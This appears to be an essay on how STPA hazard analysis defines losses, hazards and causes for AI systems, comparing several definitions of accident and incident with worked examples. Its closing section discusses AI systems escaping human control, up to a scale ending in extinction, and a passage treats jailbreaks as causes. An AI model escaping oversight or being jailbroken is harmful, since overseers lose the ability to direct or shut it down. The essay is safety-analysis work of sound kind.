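# Defining losses and accidents in safety engineering for AI systems

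## Where losses fit in a hazard analysis

Safety engineering is the discipline of building and running systems so that they do not kill people, wreck property or do other harm that those affected refuse to accept. It developed around aircraft, weapons, chemical plants and nuclear power, and engineers now apply its methods to systems that contain AI. Its central tool is the hazard analysis, a structured study, ideally done at the design stage, of how a system could cause harm and what its designers must require of it to prevent that harm.

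A hazard analysis has to start with a statement of which outcomes count as losses, because an analyst needs one to identify what could go wrong. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a car-rental company in coastal Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Cars on the local ferries move with their engines off, so the device disabled the rental cars during the crossing. Nobody could drive them ashore, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. The device protected against theft, as the rental company wanted, but its design was a serious error for the ferry operator, which needed to carry traffic. An analysis that listed only theft as a loss would have missed this error.

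Safety engineers call the outcomes on such a list losses. A loss is roughly an outcome that harms something stakeholders value and that they find unacceptable. A stakeholder is anyone with something at stake in the system. Some industries talk about preventing accidents, mishaps or adverse events instead. Leveson and Thomas chose "loss" to avoid these competing terms.

### The four steps of STPA

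System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that starts by listing the losses. Nancy Leveson, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and John Thomas describe its four steps in the STPA Handbook. One of their examples, an airliner that has just landed, illustrates all four.

Step one defines the purpose of the analysis. The stakeholders name the losses. The analysts then draw the system boundary, a line around whatever the designers or operators can at least partly control, and look for hazards inside it. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. Turning a hazard round gives a safety constraint, a condition the system must satisfy so that the hazard does not occur. For the airliner the chain goes:

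- Loss: people die or suffer injury.
- Hazard: the aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground.
- Narrower hazard: the aircraft slows too little on landing.
- Safety constraint: within a stated number of seconds after landing, the aircraft must be slowing at no less than a stated rate.

At this stage, the constraint does not specify figures or an engineering solution. It requires the aircraft to slow down, and designers decide later whether to use wheel brakes, reverse thrust or both. A constraint may also cover what must happen if prevention fails. For example, if two aircraft get too close in flight, something must detect it and act before they collide. Leveson and Thomas record the losses that each hazard can lead to. For the hazard on the ground, they list death or injury, damage to the aircraft and loss of customer satisfaction. They leave out damage to objects the aircraft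 might hit, although their example losses include it.

Step two models the system as a control structure, a hierarchy of controllers that send commands, called control actions, to the levels below and receive feedback from them. A controller may be a person, a computer or an organisation. In the example, the flight crew is above an automatic brake controller, which is above the wheel brakes. The crew arms the automatic braking, the brake controller sends the brake command, and sensors report wheel speed and whether the aircraft's weight is on its wheels. Each controller has a process model, which represents the current state of what it controls and in software may be just a few variables. An arrow in the diagram means only that a channel for the command exists. The analyst does not assume that the command will arrive, that it will be correct, or that the recipient will carry it out.

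In step three, the analyst asks when each control action would lead to a hazard. There are four possibilities: the controller does not give the command; it gives the command when it should not; it gives it too early, too late or out of order; or it stops too soon or continues too long. Each of these is an unsafe control action if the context makes it hazardous. Braking, for example, is right on landing but dangerous during a normal take-off. In the example, the unsafe control action is a missing command. The crew has armed the automatic brake, but no brake command comes as the aircraft rolls down the runway after touchdown. The analyst keeps this case on the list even though the pilots can still brake by hand, because STPA is a worst-case method and safeguards may fail.

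In step four, analysts identify loss scenarios, which describe how an unsafe control action or a hazard could come about. For example, the brake command might not come because a sensor has failed or because the runway is wet. On a wet runway, the wheels can hydroplane, skating over the water instead of spinning up, so the measured wheel speed stays low. The brake controller then receives no indication of touchdown, and its process model still represents the aircraft as airborne. It does not brake, because its designers intended it to leave the brakes alone in flight. The aircraft slows too little, which leads to the hazard and then to the loss. In other scenarios, the controller sends the correct command, but it is not carried out properly because of a wiring error, a slow actuator or an attacker who blocks the signal.

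Most of this method does not depend on the losses being deaths. Leveson and Thomas point out that analysts model the control structure and search for unsafe control actions in the same way for safety, security or privacy. In step four, analysts studying security need to ask only one further question, how an adversary could cause the flaw. The list of losses at the top therefore determines whether a study is a safety analysis or a privacy analysis. The case studies in *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which apply STPA to machine-learning systems, list losses of efficiency, reputation, creativity, diversity and accessibility alongside the traditional losses.

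### Losses without a failed component

No part breaks in the wet-runway scenario, and STPA exists largely to handle such cases. It is based on a model of how accidents happen called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Older models treat an accident as a chain of failures, so prevention means making parts reliable and putting barriers between one failure and the next. In STAMP, a loss occurs because control over the whole system was inadequate: people, machines and organisations together let it enter a state that some constraint should have ruled out. Component failures are only some of the possible causes. On this view, safety is an emergent property, which arises from how the parts interact and cannot be determined by examining each part alone.

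Under the older view, engineers study components separately and then add up the results. This assumes that each component operates independently, behaves the same alone as in the whole, and takes part in no feedback loops or other indirect interactions. Leveson and Thomas grant that these assumptions were close enough to true for the electromechanical systems of the past. Software made them less true by letting engineers connect far more things in far more ways.

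Their account of the Mars Polar Lander shows how. The spacecraft used engines to slow its descent, and its software had to shut them down the moment it landed. Sensitive sensors on the legs were used to detect the landing, but they also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. This was known, but nobody had put it in the software requirements. The programmers had also started the software early to even out the load on the processor. The software treated the false signals as a landing and shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface. The sensors, software and engines had each worked as specified.

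An airliner crashed in a similar way after landing in Moscow in 2012. The touchdown was soft and there was a crosswind, so the weight-on-wheels switches did not activate, and the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, stayed shut. The pilots expected the reversers to open as usual and called for high engine power, which instead drove the aircraft forward into a highway embankment. The rule that kept the reversers shut was a safety measure meant to stop pilots from deploying them in the air.

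Leveson and Thomas say that none of their example accidents stemmed from individual component failures, but this goes too far for one of them. In 2013, two aircraft batteries malfunctioned within two weeks, although the manufacturer had estimated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. The malfunction also cut power to the system meant to clear the smoke. That was a design flaw, but a battery had also failed. The examples still support the weaker claim that more reliable parts would not have prevented all of these losses, and that is enough here.

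The idea of failure is hard to apply to software. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that software does not fail unless the hardware beneath it does, and that it leads to losses when it does exactly what its developers intended but that behaviour is unsafe in the surrounding system. The idea is even harder to apply to machine learning, because developers choose the data and training objective but do not write down the behaviour that training produces. There may be no specification detailed enough for the component to violate.

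*Tailoring STPA for SOTIF*, by Ahlbrecht, Salem and colleagues, gives an example from automated driving. (SOTIF, "safety of the intended functionality", is the subject of ISO 21448, a standard on dangers that arise from a vehicle's capabilities and limits when nothing is broken.) Snow covers the kerb at a bus stop. The vehicle does not perceive the edge of its lane, drives over the kerb, comes too close to a person waiting there and injures them. The example does not depend on how the engineers built the perception system, but it could well be a neural network that reads camera images. Such a network would be computing what its training led it to compute from the image.

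An analyst could still call the misreading a failure, but has to know the loss before deciding which misreadings matter. The same error endangers a person standing at the stop, but only jolts the passengers if nobody is there. Failure rates are also less useful here than they are for a valve, because a probability of failure assumes that failures occur at random, and Leveson and Thomas hold that software does not satisfy this assumption. A network that misreads one snow-covered kerb is likely to misread similar ones. Leveson also expects AI to make things worse for human operators, who already have to supervise automation whose state confuses them, but she gives this forecast in one sentence, without data.

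### Failure modes and fault trees

Most hazard analysis still does not begin with a list of losses. *Model-based Hazard and Impact Analysis* (2015) classifies failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) as an inductive method. The analyst works from the bottom up, taking each component in turn, asking how it can fail and following the effects. The Handbook's example of a pressurised tank suits this method. Moisture corrodes and weakens the metal, the tank ruptures under pressure, and fragments injure people or damage equipment. An FMEA would start at the corroding metal and work towards the fragments. A variant, failure modes and effects criticality analysis, keeps only the failures that can lead to a critical loss, so someone must first decide which losses are critical. Plain FMEA relies on similar knowledge implicitly, since the analyst needs some idea of harm to tell how far to follow an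 effect. Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction. As *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) describes it, the analyst first fixes one undesired "top level event", then works down to the combinations of faults that could produce it. For the tank, that event might be the rupture. If the tank could also leak slowly into a stream, the leak would need its own tree, and nothing in the rupture tree would prompt the analyst to draw it.

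STPA also takes its losses from outside the method, from stakeholders, managers, regulators or customers. It adds a place to record them and a rule that every later result must trace back to them.

In 2018 Leveson and Thomas wrote that in every comparison STPA had found all the scenarios the older methods found and many others, at much lower cost, citing presentations at STPA workshops as evidence. In 2026 Leveson described scientific evaluations and comparisons with the traditional tools as "beginning". The later statement is safer to rely on, particularly since both come from the method's developers.

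### The 2025 standard

The Handbook is an optional guide. In March 2025, SAE International, which publishes technical standards for the vehicle and aerospace industries, issued a formal standard, *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025), known to engineers as J3307. It sets out terms, steps and deliverables in 42 pages. A company can cite it when a contract or regulator demands a safety assessment, so a change to its wording would matter more than a change to a textbook's.

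STPA itself has hardly changed. Its four major steps all appear in SAE J3307, which Vernacchia (2025), chair of the task force behind it, presents in *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard*. J3307 covers what an analysis must contain, while an SAE recommended practice, J3187, covers how to carry it out. The task force used SAE's existing FMEA standard as its template. Vernacchia (2025), in *Learnings from Creation of SAE J3307*, recalls that this precedent settled the matter when one member of the approving body wanted to demote J3307 to a recommended practice.

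The best public evidence of J3307's vocabulary is a table of STPA terms that Ahlbrecht and colleagues credit jointly to the Handbook and J3307. Its definitions of hazard and unsafe control action are the Handbook's, but its definition of loss is different. In the Handbook, a loss "involves something of value to stakeholders", and the examples end with anything else stakeholders find unacceptable. In the table, a loss is the inability to keep or maintain something that a stakeholder values, and the word "unacceptable" does not appear. Ahlbrecht and colleagues do not mark which definitions come from which document, but this one presumably comes from J3307, since the wording is not the Handbook's. The standard has not dropped the idea of unacceptability altogether, because SAE's abstract still gives its purpose as dealing with misbehaviours "that lead to unacceptable losses".

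## What counts as a loss and what counts as an accident

In STPA, a loss is an outcome in which something stakeholders value is gone or damaged. Most other definitions in safety engineering describe an event, and several also set conditions on how the event came about. Those conditions can exclude sabotage, a permitted discharge into a river, or an illness that takes years to develop.

### The definitions side by side

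Leveson's lecture slides, *A Systems Approach to Safety and Cybersecurity*, define an accident as "any undesired and unplanned event that results in a loss". Her examples of losses include death, property damage, pollution, mission loss, damaged reputation, delayed product launches and legal trouble. This range is about as wide as the STPA Handbook's, but the definition restricts the event, which must be both undesired and unplanned. Leveson introduces the definition with the equation "Accident = Loss", which is shorthand, since she defines the accident as the event and the loss as its result.

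Leveson and Thomas's definition of a loss does not require an event. Their wording, that a loss "involves something of value to stakeholders", is too broad if read strictly, because a successful heart operation also involves something the patient values. Their examples narrow the definition to cases where the valued thing is lost, damaged or leaked and somebody finds that unacceptable. This excludes harm that everyone concerned accepts, such as the wear on a brake pad.

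The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a military standard known as MIL-STD-882E, uses the term "mishap" for one or more events that unintentionally kill or injure people, make them ill through their work, damage or destroy equipment or property, or damage the environment. This list is exhaustive, so it excludes a failed mission, a leaked file or a ruined reputation. Leveson, in *Engineering a Safer and More Secure World*, cites MIL-STD-882 for a list that includes mission loss and business harm, but the 2012 definition contains neither. The standard also defines "monetary loss" as the estimated cost of a mishap in repairs, clean-up, injuries and fines. STPA uses "loss" in a different sense, so an analyst who moves between the two has to keep the meanings separate.

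For AI, the most widely shared definitions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that wanted common terms for collecting reports across countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, drew on more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments. Their AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

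- injury or other harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

They call an event or circumstance an AI hazard if the harm has not happened but "could plausibly" follow. In STPA, by contrast, a hazard is a state of the system, never an event.

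In their notes, Perset and Aranda define the four kinds of harm broadly. Health includes mental health, property includes an organisation's finances and reputation, and misinformation comes under rights. A developer can cause an AI incident before releasing anything, for instance by infringing copyright when training a model. A mission that fails without hurting anyone has no category of its own, though it might count as a financial harm.

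The OECD does not seem to have revised these definitions since. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) repeats them unchanged. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* also uses them, and an OECD paper (2026) still sorts media reports into AI incidents and AI hazards.

### The condition "unplanned"

Under her list of losses, Leveson adds that the definition "includes inadvertent and intentional" losses. In her other lecture, she explains that the intentional ones are security losses. Including them is hard to reconcile with the word "unplanned", since saboteurs plan what they do.

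Leveson probably means "unplanned" from the operator's point of view, so an attack is unplanned however carefully the attacker prepared it. This reading covers theft and sabotage, but not harm that the operator planned. For example, if a power station discharges warm water into a river every day under a permit and the fish die, the people who fished there have lost something even though the operator planned the discharge.

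The Department of Defense standard makes an exception for this case. It defines a mishap as unintentional harm, then extends the term to planned events, but only for environmental damage. The exception makes the standard slightly inconsistent, because a hazard is still defined as a condition that could lead to an "unplanned event". Read literally, the standard allows the daily discharge to cause a mishap without there being any hazard for the analyst to record. The word "unplanned" is presumably meant to describe the usual case, but the standard's definitions are mandatory for those who use it.

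The same event can also be planned under one description and unplanned under another. Leveson and Thomas describe navy aircraft that were transporting missiles. As part of a planned test, one pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the software would substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position. The plan was to fire a missile, but not a live one, so whether this was an "unplanned event" depends on how much detail the analyst puts into the description. MIL-STD-882E avoids this problem because it applies "unintentional" to the harm.

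A military standard needs a word like "unintentional" in its definition of a mishap, because weapons are supposed to destroy things and every successful strike would otherwise count as one. But the word can exclude too much, such as civilian deaths that the planners of a strike foresaw and accepted. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, describes a September 2023 amendment that added a separate term, "civilian harm". It covers civilian casualties and damage to civilian objects from military operations during hostilities, whether or not the harm was intentional. The amendment came out of a departmental plan to protect civilians, which asked for weapon features such as a way to abort after launch. Hales lists no change to the definition of a mishap, which still requires the harm to be unintentional.

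Leveson and Thomas avoid the problem by defining a loss separately from its cause. Stakeholders list death or injury as a loss, and in step four, when analysts identify loss scenarios, they consider whether a saboteur, a storm or a tired operator might cause it. The Handbook advises keeping causes such as "human error" out of the losses and words such as "accidental" and "unintended" out of the hazards. For a weapon, "unacceptable to the stakeholders" replaces "unintentional" as the test that keeps the target's destruction off the list, since no stakeholder objects to it. The drawback is that the list of losses depends heavily on who counts as a stakeholder.

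Leveson's example of Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges used to enrich uranium, illustrates the practical gain. The loss is damage to the centrifuges, and the hazard is that they spin too fast. In one scenario, the centrifuges are already at maximum speed, but the controller's process model has them below it, so the controller orders them to spin faster. A faulty sensor or an attacker could cause that error, and a mechanical speed limiter protects the centrifuges in either case. Leveson concludes that intent is the key difference between safety and security but "usually doesn't matter in prevention". Intent can still matter because an attacker who learns about the limiter, unlike a faulty sensor, may target it next.

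### Accidents in AI research

AI researchers adopted a narrower sense of the word "accident". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, uses it for unintended, harmful behaviour that arises from poor design of an AI system. This definition suited a machine learning research agenda because it covered problems that better design might solve and excluded deliberate misuse.

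Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that the common division of AI risks into accidents and misuse leaves out a third kind, which they called structural risk. It arises when AI changes the conditions under which people and organisations act, for example when competition pushes developers to release systems before they are safe. Structural risk can arise even when no single system malfunctions and no one intends harm.

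Accident, misuse and structure are more useful as names for kinds of cause than as names for what an analysis should prevent. In the earlier example, an automated vehicle drives over a snow-covered kerb and injures a person at a bus stop. The network may have misread the snow, which would make this an accident in the sense of Amodei and colleagues. Somebody may have tampered with the cameras, which would make it misuse. Or the company may have skipped its winter tests for fear of losing to a rival, which would make the cause structural. The injury is the same in each case, and the first and last explanations could easily both be true.

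An analyst who wants to prevent "accidents" would look for the misreading and could ignore the tampering as out of scope. The sorting also depends on facts that usually emerge only from an investigation, but the stakeholders have to write their list before anything has gone wrong. If the list contains only "death or injury", the analyst can still consider all three explanations at step four.

Later work on AI policy has tended to use "incident" and to leave the cause open. Perset and Aranda treat harm from intentional misuse the same way as harm from a malfunction. Perset and colleagues designed a reporting form with 29 items, seven of them compulsory, including separate items for cause and harm. In the first, the reporter states how the AI system was related to the incident, with options that include direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act, human error, and "overreliance and intentional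 misuse". In the second, the reporter states the type of harm, which can be done before the cause is known.

There is agreement only on this general direction. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. It uses a working definition that includes near misses as well as harm, but cautions that this definition may not be ideal or ready to use as is.

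The OECD definition's only condition on cause is that an AI system must have played some part. A register of AI incidents needs this condition to exclude ordinary car crashes, but a list of losses for a hazard analysis does not, because the analyst has already chosen which system to study.

### Four test cases

The definitions differ on how to classify a near miss, a deliberate attack, harm that builds up without a distinct event, and harm from a system that meets its specification. The table gives the plainest reading of each definition.

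| Definition | Near miss | Deliberate attack | Slow harm without an event | Harm within specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident, Leveson | No | Yes, if "unplanned" means unplanned by the operator | Doubtful | Yes, if unplanned |
| Loss, Leveson and Thomas | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mishap, Department of Defense | No | No | Partly | Yes, if unintentional |
| AI incident, Perset and Aranda | No, an AI hazard | Yes | Yes | Yes |
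| Accident, Amodei and colleagues | No | No | Only if unintended and due to poor design | Only if unintended and due to poor design |

Suppose the vehicle at the bus stop enters a hazardous state and mounts the kerb, but stops a hand's breadth from the person waiting, who is unhurt. Anyone collecting reports should include this near miss, since investigators can learn as much about the causes from it as from an injury. Both the OECD's "AI hazard" and the 2025 working definition of an incident cover it. It doesn't need a new entry in the list of losses, because "death or injury" already covers what nearly happened. The analyst should still check the other entries, because the same event can also cause a loss to someone else. If the sudden stop threw a passenger against a seat, that counts as a loss.

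The word "event" makes slow harm hard to classify. An AI scheduler in a warehouse might set a pace of work slightly too fast for human wrists. Nothing happens on any particular day, but after four years many of the workers have lasting injuries. This is difficult to call an accident in Leveson's sense, because no one can point to the event. It fits the definition of a mishap better, since that definition includes occupational illness and its "series of events" could perhaps cover a thousand shifts. Perset and Aranda cover the case more directly by including a "circumstance" in their wording, and they note that small incidents can accumulate into a serious one and that the harm may be prolonged. In STPA, the injured wrists are a loss however long they took to develop.

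Slow harm may go unrecorded even when a definition covers it. The OECD's monitor draws its cases from the news. Software groups articles about the same event, and language models then classify each event as an AI incident, an AI hazard or unrelated. The OECD says the monitor adds further articles to an event for up to four days. The warehouse could probably enter such a system only after a union sued or a newspaper ran an investigation. The OECD expects the monitor to hold only a subset of all incidents, and plans to add open submissions and court rulings.

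The five definitions differ less on systems that harm people while meeting their specification, because none of them requires that anything failed. Leveson cites the aircraft batteries of 2013, whose malfunction also shut down the ventilation that should have cleared the smoke. She notes that the software satisfied all its requirements, but "the requirements were unsafe". Any of the definitions could cover harm from that smoke.

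A harm can be a loss without being an accident when the system's specification calls for it. Suppose an insurer orders a model that will reject a fixed share of valid claims, and some of the claimants go without treatment. The model works as specified and the insurer planned the result, so every definition of an accident that requires unplanned or unintended harm excludes the case. It can still be an AI incident, and it is a loss if the claimants count as stakeholders, though an analysis that the insurer commissions for itself might leave them out.

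### Losses and loss functions

In machine learning, "loss" has an unrelated meaning. A loss function compares a model's outputs on a set of examples with the correct answers and returns a single number, which is smaller when the match is better. Training adjusts the model to reduce this number. The number measures error on data, so it can fall while stakeholders lose something they value.

In an invented example, a network uses camera images from a vehicle to estimate the probability *p* that a person is in the way. The vehicle brakes if *p* is above 0.5. Of the 1,000 training images, 990 show an empty road and 10 show a person. Cross-entropy, a common loss function, is −ln *p* for an image with a person and −ln(1 − *p*) for an image without one, averaged over all the images.

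Early in training, the network gives 0.1 for every empty road and 0.6 for every person:

(990 × 0.105 + 10 × 0.511) / 1,000 ≈ 0.109

Later it gives 0.01 for every empty road and 0.2 for every person:

(990 × 0.010 + 10 × 1.609) / 1,000 ≈ 0.026

The value of the loss function has fallen by about three quarters, and by that measure the later network is much better. But it no longer brakes for any of the 10 people, all of whom the earlier network braked for. Its score is lower because it is more confident about empty roads, which make up 99 per cent of the images. If the developers put the later version on the street, the vehicle will run somebody over despite the improvement shown in the training log.

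The developers can repair this fault by giving more weight to the images that show a person. With these numbers, a weight of nine is just enough to put the earlier network ahead. The data don't determine that weight, so the developers have to decide how much worse it is to hit a person than to brake unnecessarily, and for that they need to know what the stakeholders refuse to lose. Even a well-chosen weight only affects images like those in the training set. If none of the 10 people was standing in snow, the loss function contains no information about the person at the snow-covered bus stop.

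## Telling a loss from a hazard and from a cause

Suppose a public agency uses a model to help decide who gets housing benefit, and asks its staff what must not happen. One person worries that the agency will wrongly refuse a family's claim. Another worries that the model is biased, and a third worries that this year's claims will look different from last year's. Only the wrongful refusal is a loss. Bias and unfamiliar claims matter because they can lead to losses.

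In STPA, losses are outcomes that stakeholders cannot accept, hazards are system states that can lead to losses, and causes are what put the system into those states. Only hazards have to be something the designers or operators can prevent.

To sort an item, the analyst can ask whether stakeholders would still object to it if it led to nothing else. If they would, it is a loss. Otherwise, it is probably a hazard if it is a bad state of the whole system, and it is a cause if it is a fault in one part or a change in the surroundings.

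### The nuclear power plant

Leveson and Thomas explain the difference between a loss and a hazard with a nuclear power plant near a city. If the plant releases radioactive material and the wind blows towards the city, people may die. The plant's engineers cannot control the wind and may have no say over where the city is, but they can control the release, so the release is the hazard and the deaths are the loss. A relief valve that sticks open would be a cause, though Leveson and Thomas do not name one.

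The system boundary here encloses the plant but not the wind or the city. Leveson and Thomas distinguish hazards from losses mainly because the designers' control is limited. If the engineers aimed only to prevent deaths, their success would depend partly on the weather, but they can prevent the release in any weather.

Starting with the valve would be too narrow, because the plant could also release radioactive material if an operator misread a gauge or if the software opened a working valve exactly as its specification required. Leveson and Thomas therefore keep individual components out of the hazards. They classify "brake failure", "hydraulic leak" and "operator is distracted" as possible causes, not hazards.

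The system boundary limits which hazards count, but losses can occur outside it. The people of the city live outside the boundary, and their deaths still count as losses. Leveson and Thomas also list environmental damage, a failed mission and lost power generation as losses the release can lead to.

### What makes a state a hazard

According to Leveson and Thomas, a hazard must be a state or condition of the system, must lead to a loss in some worst-case environment, and must be something to prevent.

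The phrase "worst-case environment" means that a hazard can occur without causing a loss if conditions happen to be favourable. In another of their examples, a chemical plant releases toxic material, but the wind and weather keep it away from workers and towns. The release hurts nobody but is still a hazard, because it would have reached people in other weather. The analyst does not need to know how often the wind blows towards the town to classify it as one. Checking the whole list of losses before concluding that none occurred is also useful. If the material settled on a lake and killed the fish, the release caused an environmental loss.

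Under the worst-case criterion alone, almost any state would count as a hazard. An aircraft in flight can crash if conditions are bad enough, so flight would be a hazard. Leveson and Thomas exclude flight because an aircraft has to fly to do its job. The conditions considered also need a limit, since a meteorite strike could lead to a loss from nearly any state. A sensible limit is the worst conditions the system could encounter during its working life.

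Two of the Handbook's own example hazards fit the definition poorly: a satellite that cannot collect scientific data and a drone that does not complete its surveillance mission. Each leads only to loss of mission and almost restates that loss. Whether a release kills people in the city depends on the wind, but these hazards lead to the loss without any condition outside the system. "The drone is outside its surveillance area" would be a more useful hazard, because the mission could still succeed if the drone got back in time.

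Leveson and Thomas also warn against using the word "unsafe" when describing a hazard, because the list of hazards is supposed to define what unsafe means. An analyst who writes "The model gives an unsafe answer" still has to work out which answers are dangerous, and to whom.

### Common AI phrases

In the benefits example, suppose one model scores each claim and a language model summarises the claimant's documents. A caseworker reads the score and the summary, then decides the claim. The supplier controls only the models, so it might draw the boundary around them. The agency also controls the caseworkers, the appeals process and the choice of which claims to send to the models, so it would draw the boundary around the whole service. Some of the phrases change category between these two analyses.

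| Phrase | Boundary around the models | Boundary around the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denial of a benefit | Loss | Loss, or a hazard if stakeholders object only to what follows |
| Biased model | Hazard | Cause |
| Hallucination | Hazard | Cause |
| Jailbreak | Cause | Cause |
| Distribution shift | Cause | Cause |

A wrongful denial costs the claimant money, and most claimants would object to it even if the agency paid them later, so it is a loss. But it also has features of a hazard, because it is a state of the agency's service that the agency can prevent, and it may lead to eviction if the claimant has no savings and the landlord will not wait. The classification depends on whether stakeholders object to the denial itself. If they would accept a denial that the agency reversed the next day, the denial is a hazard and the eviction is the loss. The claimant's savings and the landlord's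 response are then environmental conditions, like the wind at the nuclear plant. A denial is not a hazard merely because it happens inside the system boundary, since the Handbook's example losses include damage to the vehicle itself.

The scoring model is one component of the agency's service, so bias in the model can be one cause of a hazard. The hazard is that the service refuses eligible claimants from one group more often than others. For the supplier, the models are the whole system, so a model that gives lower scores to eligible members of one group is itself in a hazardous state.

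Microsoft's *Types of AI harm*, a page of design guidance, lists "biased output" as a harm. Under the STPA definitions, a biased output is a loss only once it has harmed someone. A biased output that insults its reader can do this immediately, but a biased score harms no one until someone acts on it. Microsoft adds that harm from bias often does not show in individual outputs and may emerge only as a pattern across many users. An analyst should therefore describe the hazard over many claims, for example as a difference in refusal rates.

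A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. The summary might wrongly state that a claimant owns a second home, but the error goes no further if the caseworker checks the documents. The agency's hazard is that caseworkers decide claims on facts that nobody has checked, and the hallucination is one cause of a wrong fact. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar hazard in its analysis of a coding agent inside an AI company: the company integrates AI-generated outputs without effective independent verification. This wording covers outputs that are wrong for any reason. In a tool for writing fiction, invention would not be a hazard, because the tool has to invent things to do its job.

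A jailbreak is an input that a user writes to make a model do something its developers trained it to refuse. A claimant who tries one is part of the environment, and the actions of people in the environment cannot be hazards of the system. The hazard is the result, such as the language model revealing one claimant's medical letters to another. A caseworker's jailbreak would come from inside the agency's boundary, but it would still be a cause, because it explains how the disclosure came about. However, people also use "jailbreak" for a model that no longer follows its restrictions, and the supplier could reasonably list that state as a hazard.

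Distribution shift means that the data a model receives in use differ from its training data. A new law might bring in claims from self-employed people, of whom the training data contained very few. The agency cannot prevent the law from changing, but it can stop using the model for kinds of claims that nobody has tested it on, so the hazard is continuing to use the model for them. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, also place distribution shift among the causes. In their scenario, the people in charge assume that the training data still match the data in use, the model performs poorly on the new data, and monitoring does not detect the change. Carlucci and colleagues list the corresponding hazard, which is that the AI system receives a problem beyond its "validated operational profile", the range of work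 for which someone has shown it to be suitable.

### Choosing the boundary

Both boundaries in the benefits example are valid. Leveson and Thomas describe a system as "an abstraction conceived by the analyst", and the supplier and the agency control different things. But the supplier's analysis cannot include the hazard that caseworkers approve whatever the model outputs, because the caseworkers are outside its boundary. The agency therefore needs its own analysis, in which the supplier's hazards appear as causes.

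A wider boundary can also turn one party's loss into another's hazard. Carlucci and colleagues draw the boundary around an AI developer, so if someone steals its model, the loss is the developer's valuable property. The theft may not have hurt anyone else in society yet, but a powerful model is now in unknown hands. Carlucci and colleagues call this a liability at the level of society, and in STPA's terms it is a hazard.

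They keep to the developer's point of view because they expect that mixing the two levels would make the analysis too diffuse to produce usable requirements. So they treat loss of life as a loss for society and leave it out. But a developer could keep a narrow boundary and still list deaths outside the company as a loss, as in the nuclear plant example, by limiting only its hazards to states it can prevent.

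### Loss of control of an AI system

"Loss of control" is harder to classify, because different authors use it for a loss, a hazard or a cause. Barrett and colleagues quote two prominent definitions. The International AI Safety Report uses the term for a scenario in which one or more AI systems are no longer under anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Neither definition mentions an injury, so it is unclear from them whether losing control is itself the loss.

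Francesca Gomez argued in a 2025 blog post that it is. As Barrett and colleagues report her view, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Losing control of an AI system harms people psychologically.
2. People need protection from that harm whatever else the system does.
3. An outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable in itself is a loss.
4. Loss of control is therefore a loss, alongside death and financial loss.

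The problem with this argument is that psychological harm depends on what people know. If an AI system escaped control and nobody noticed, nobody would be distressed, yet the escape would be at least as worrying. A false report of an escape could cause the same distress as a real one. If the distress is what makes loss of control unacceptable, an analyst can list the distress directly as a loss and treat loss of control as a hazard that leads to it. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which rates the severity of harm in reported incidents, has psychological harm as one of its 13 categories.

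The argument is stronger if it starts from self-government instead of distress. People value making decisions about their own lives and institutions, not only the results. An adult whose guardian manages her money well has still lost something. If AI systems took over a country's decisions for good, its people would have lost something too, however comfortably they lived. This argument applies to governments and armies, but hardly to a warehouse scheduler, which nobody values controlling for its own sake. It also supports a narrower entry on the list than "loss of control", because few of a dictator's subjects would count it as a loss if he lost control of his surveillance system.

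On the more common view, loss of control is a hazard:

1. A hazard leads to a loss in some worst-case environment, but may pass without one.
2. An AI system outside human control may or may not harm anyone, depending on what it does and who relies on it.
3. Designers and operators can take steps to keep the system under control.
4. Loss of control is therefore a hazard, and the losses are the deaths, damage or other harm that may follow.

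Barrett and colleagues illustrate this view with a person whose well-being depends on a system that humanity no longer controls. The person may be unhurt so far, but is in the same position as the city near the nuclear plant. The second premise is the weak point because it assumes that control has no value of its own. That assumption is reasonable for most systems, but it contradicts the argument from self-government.

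The hazard view fits the scale in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), which grades loss of control by how severe and lasting the resulting harm is. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* summarizes the scale as three degrees. "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience, but too little to reach the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but not impossible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. On this scale, an AI system that stayed permanently out of control but hurt nobody would not reach the strict degree, although it would meet the definition in the International AI Safety Report.

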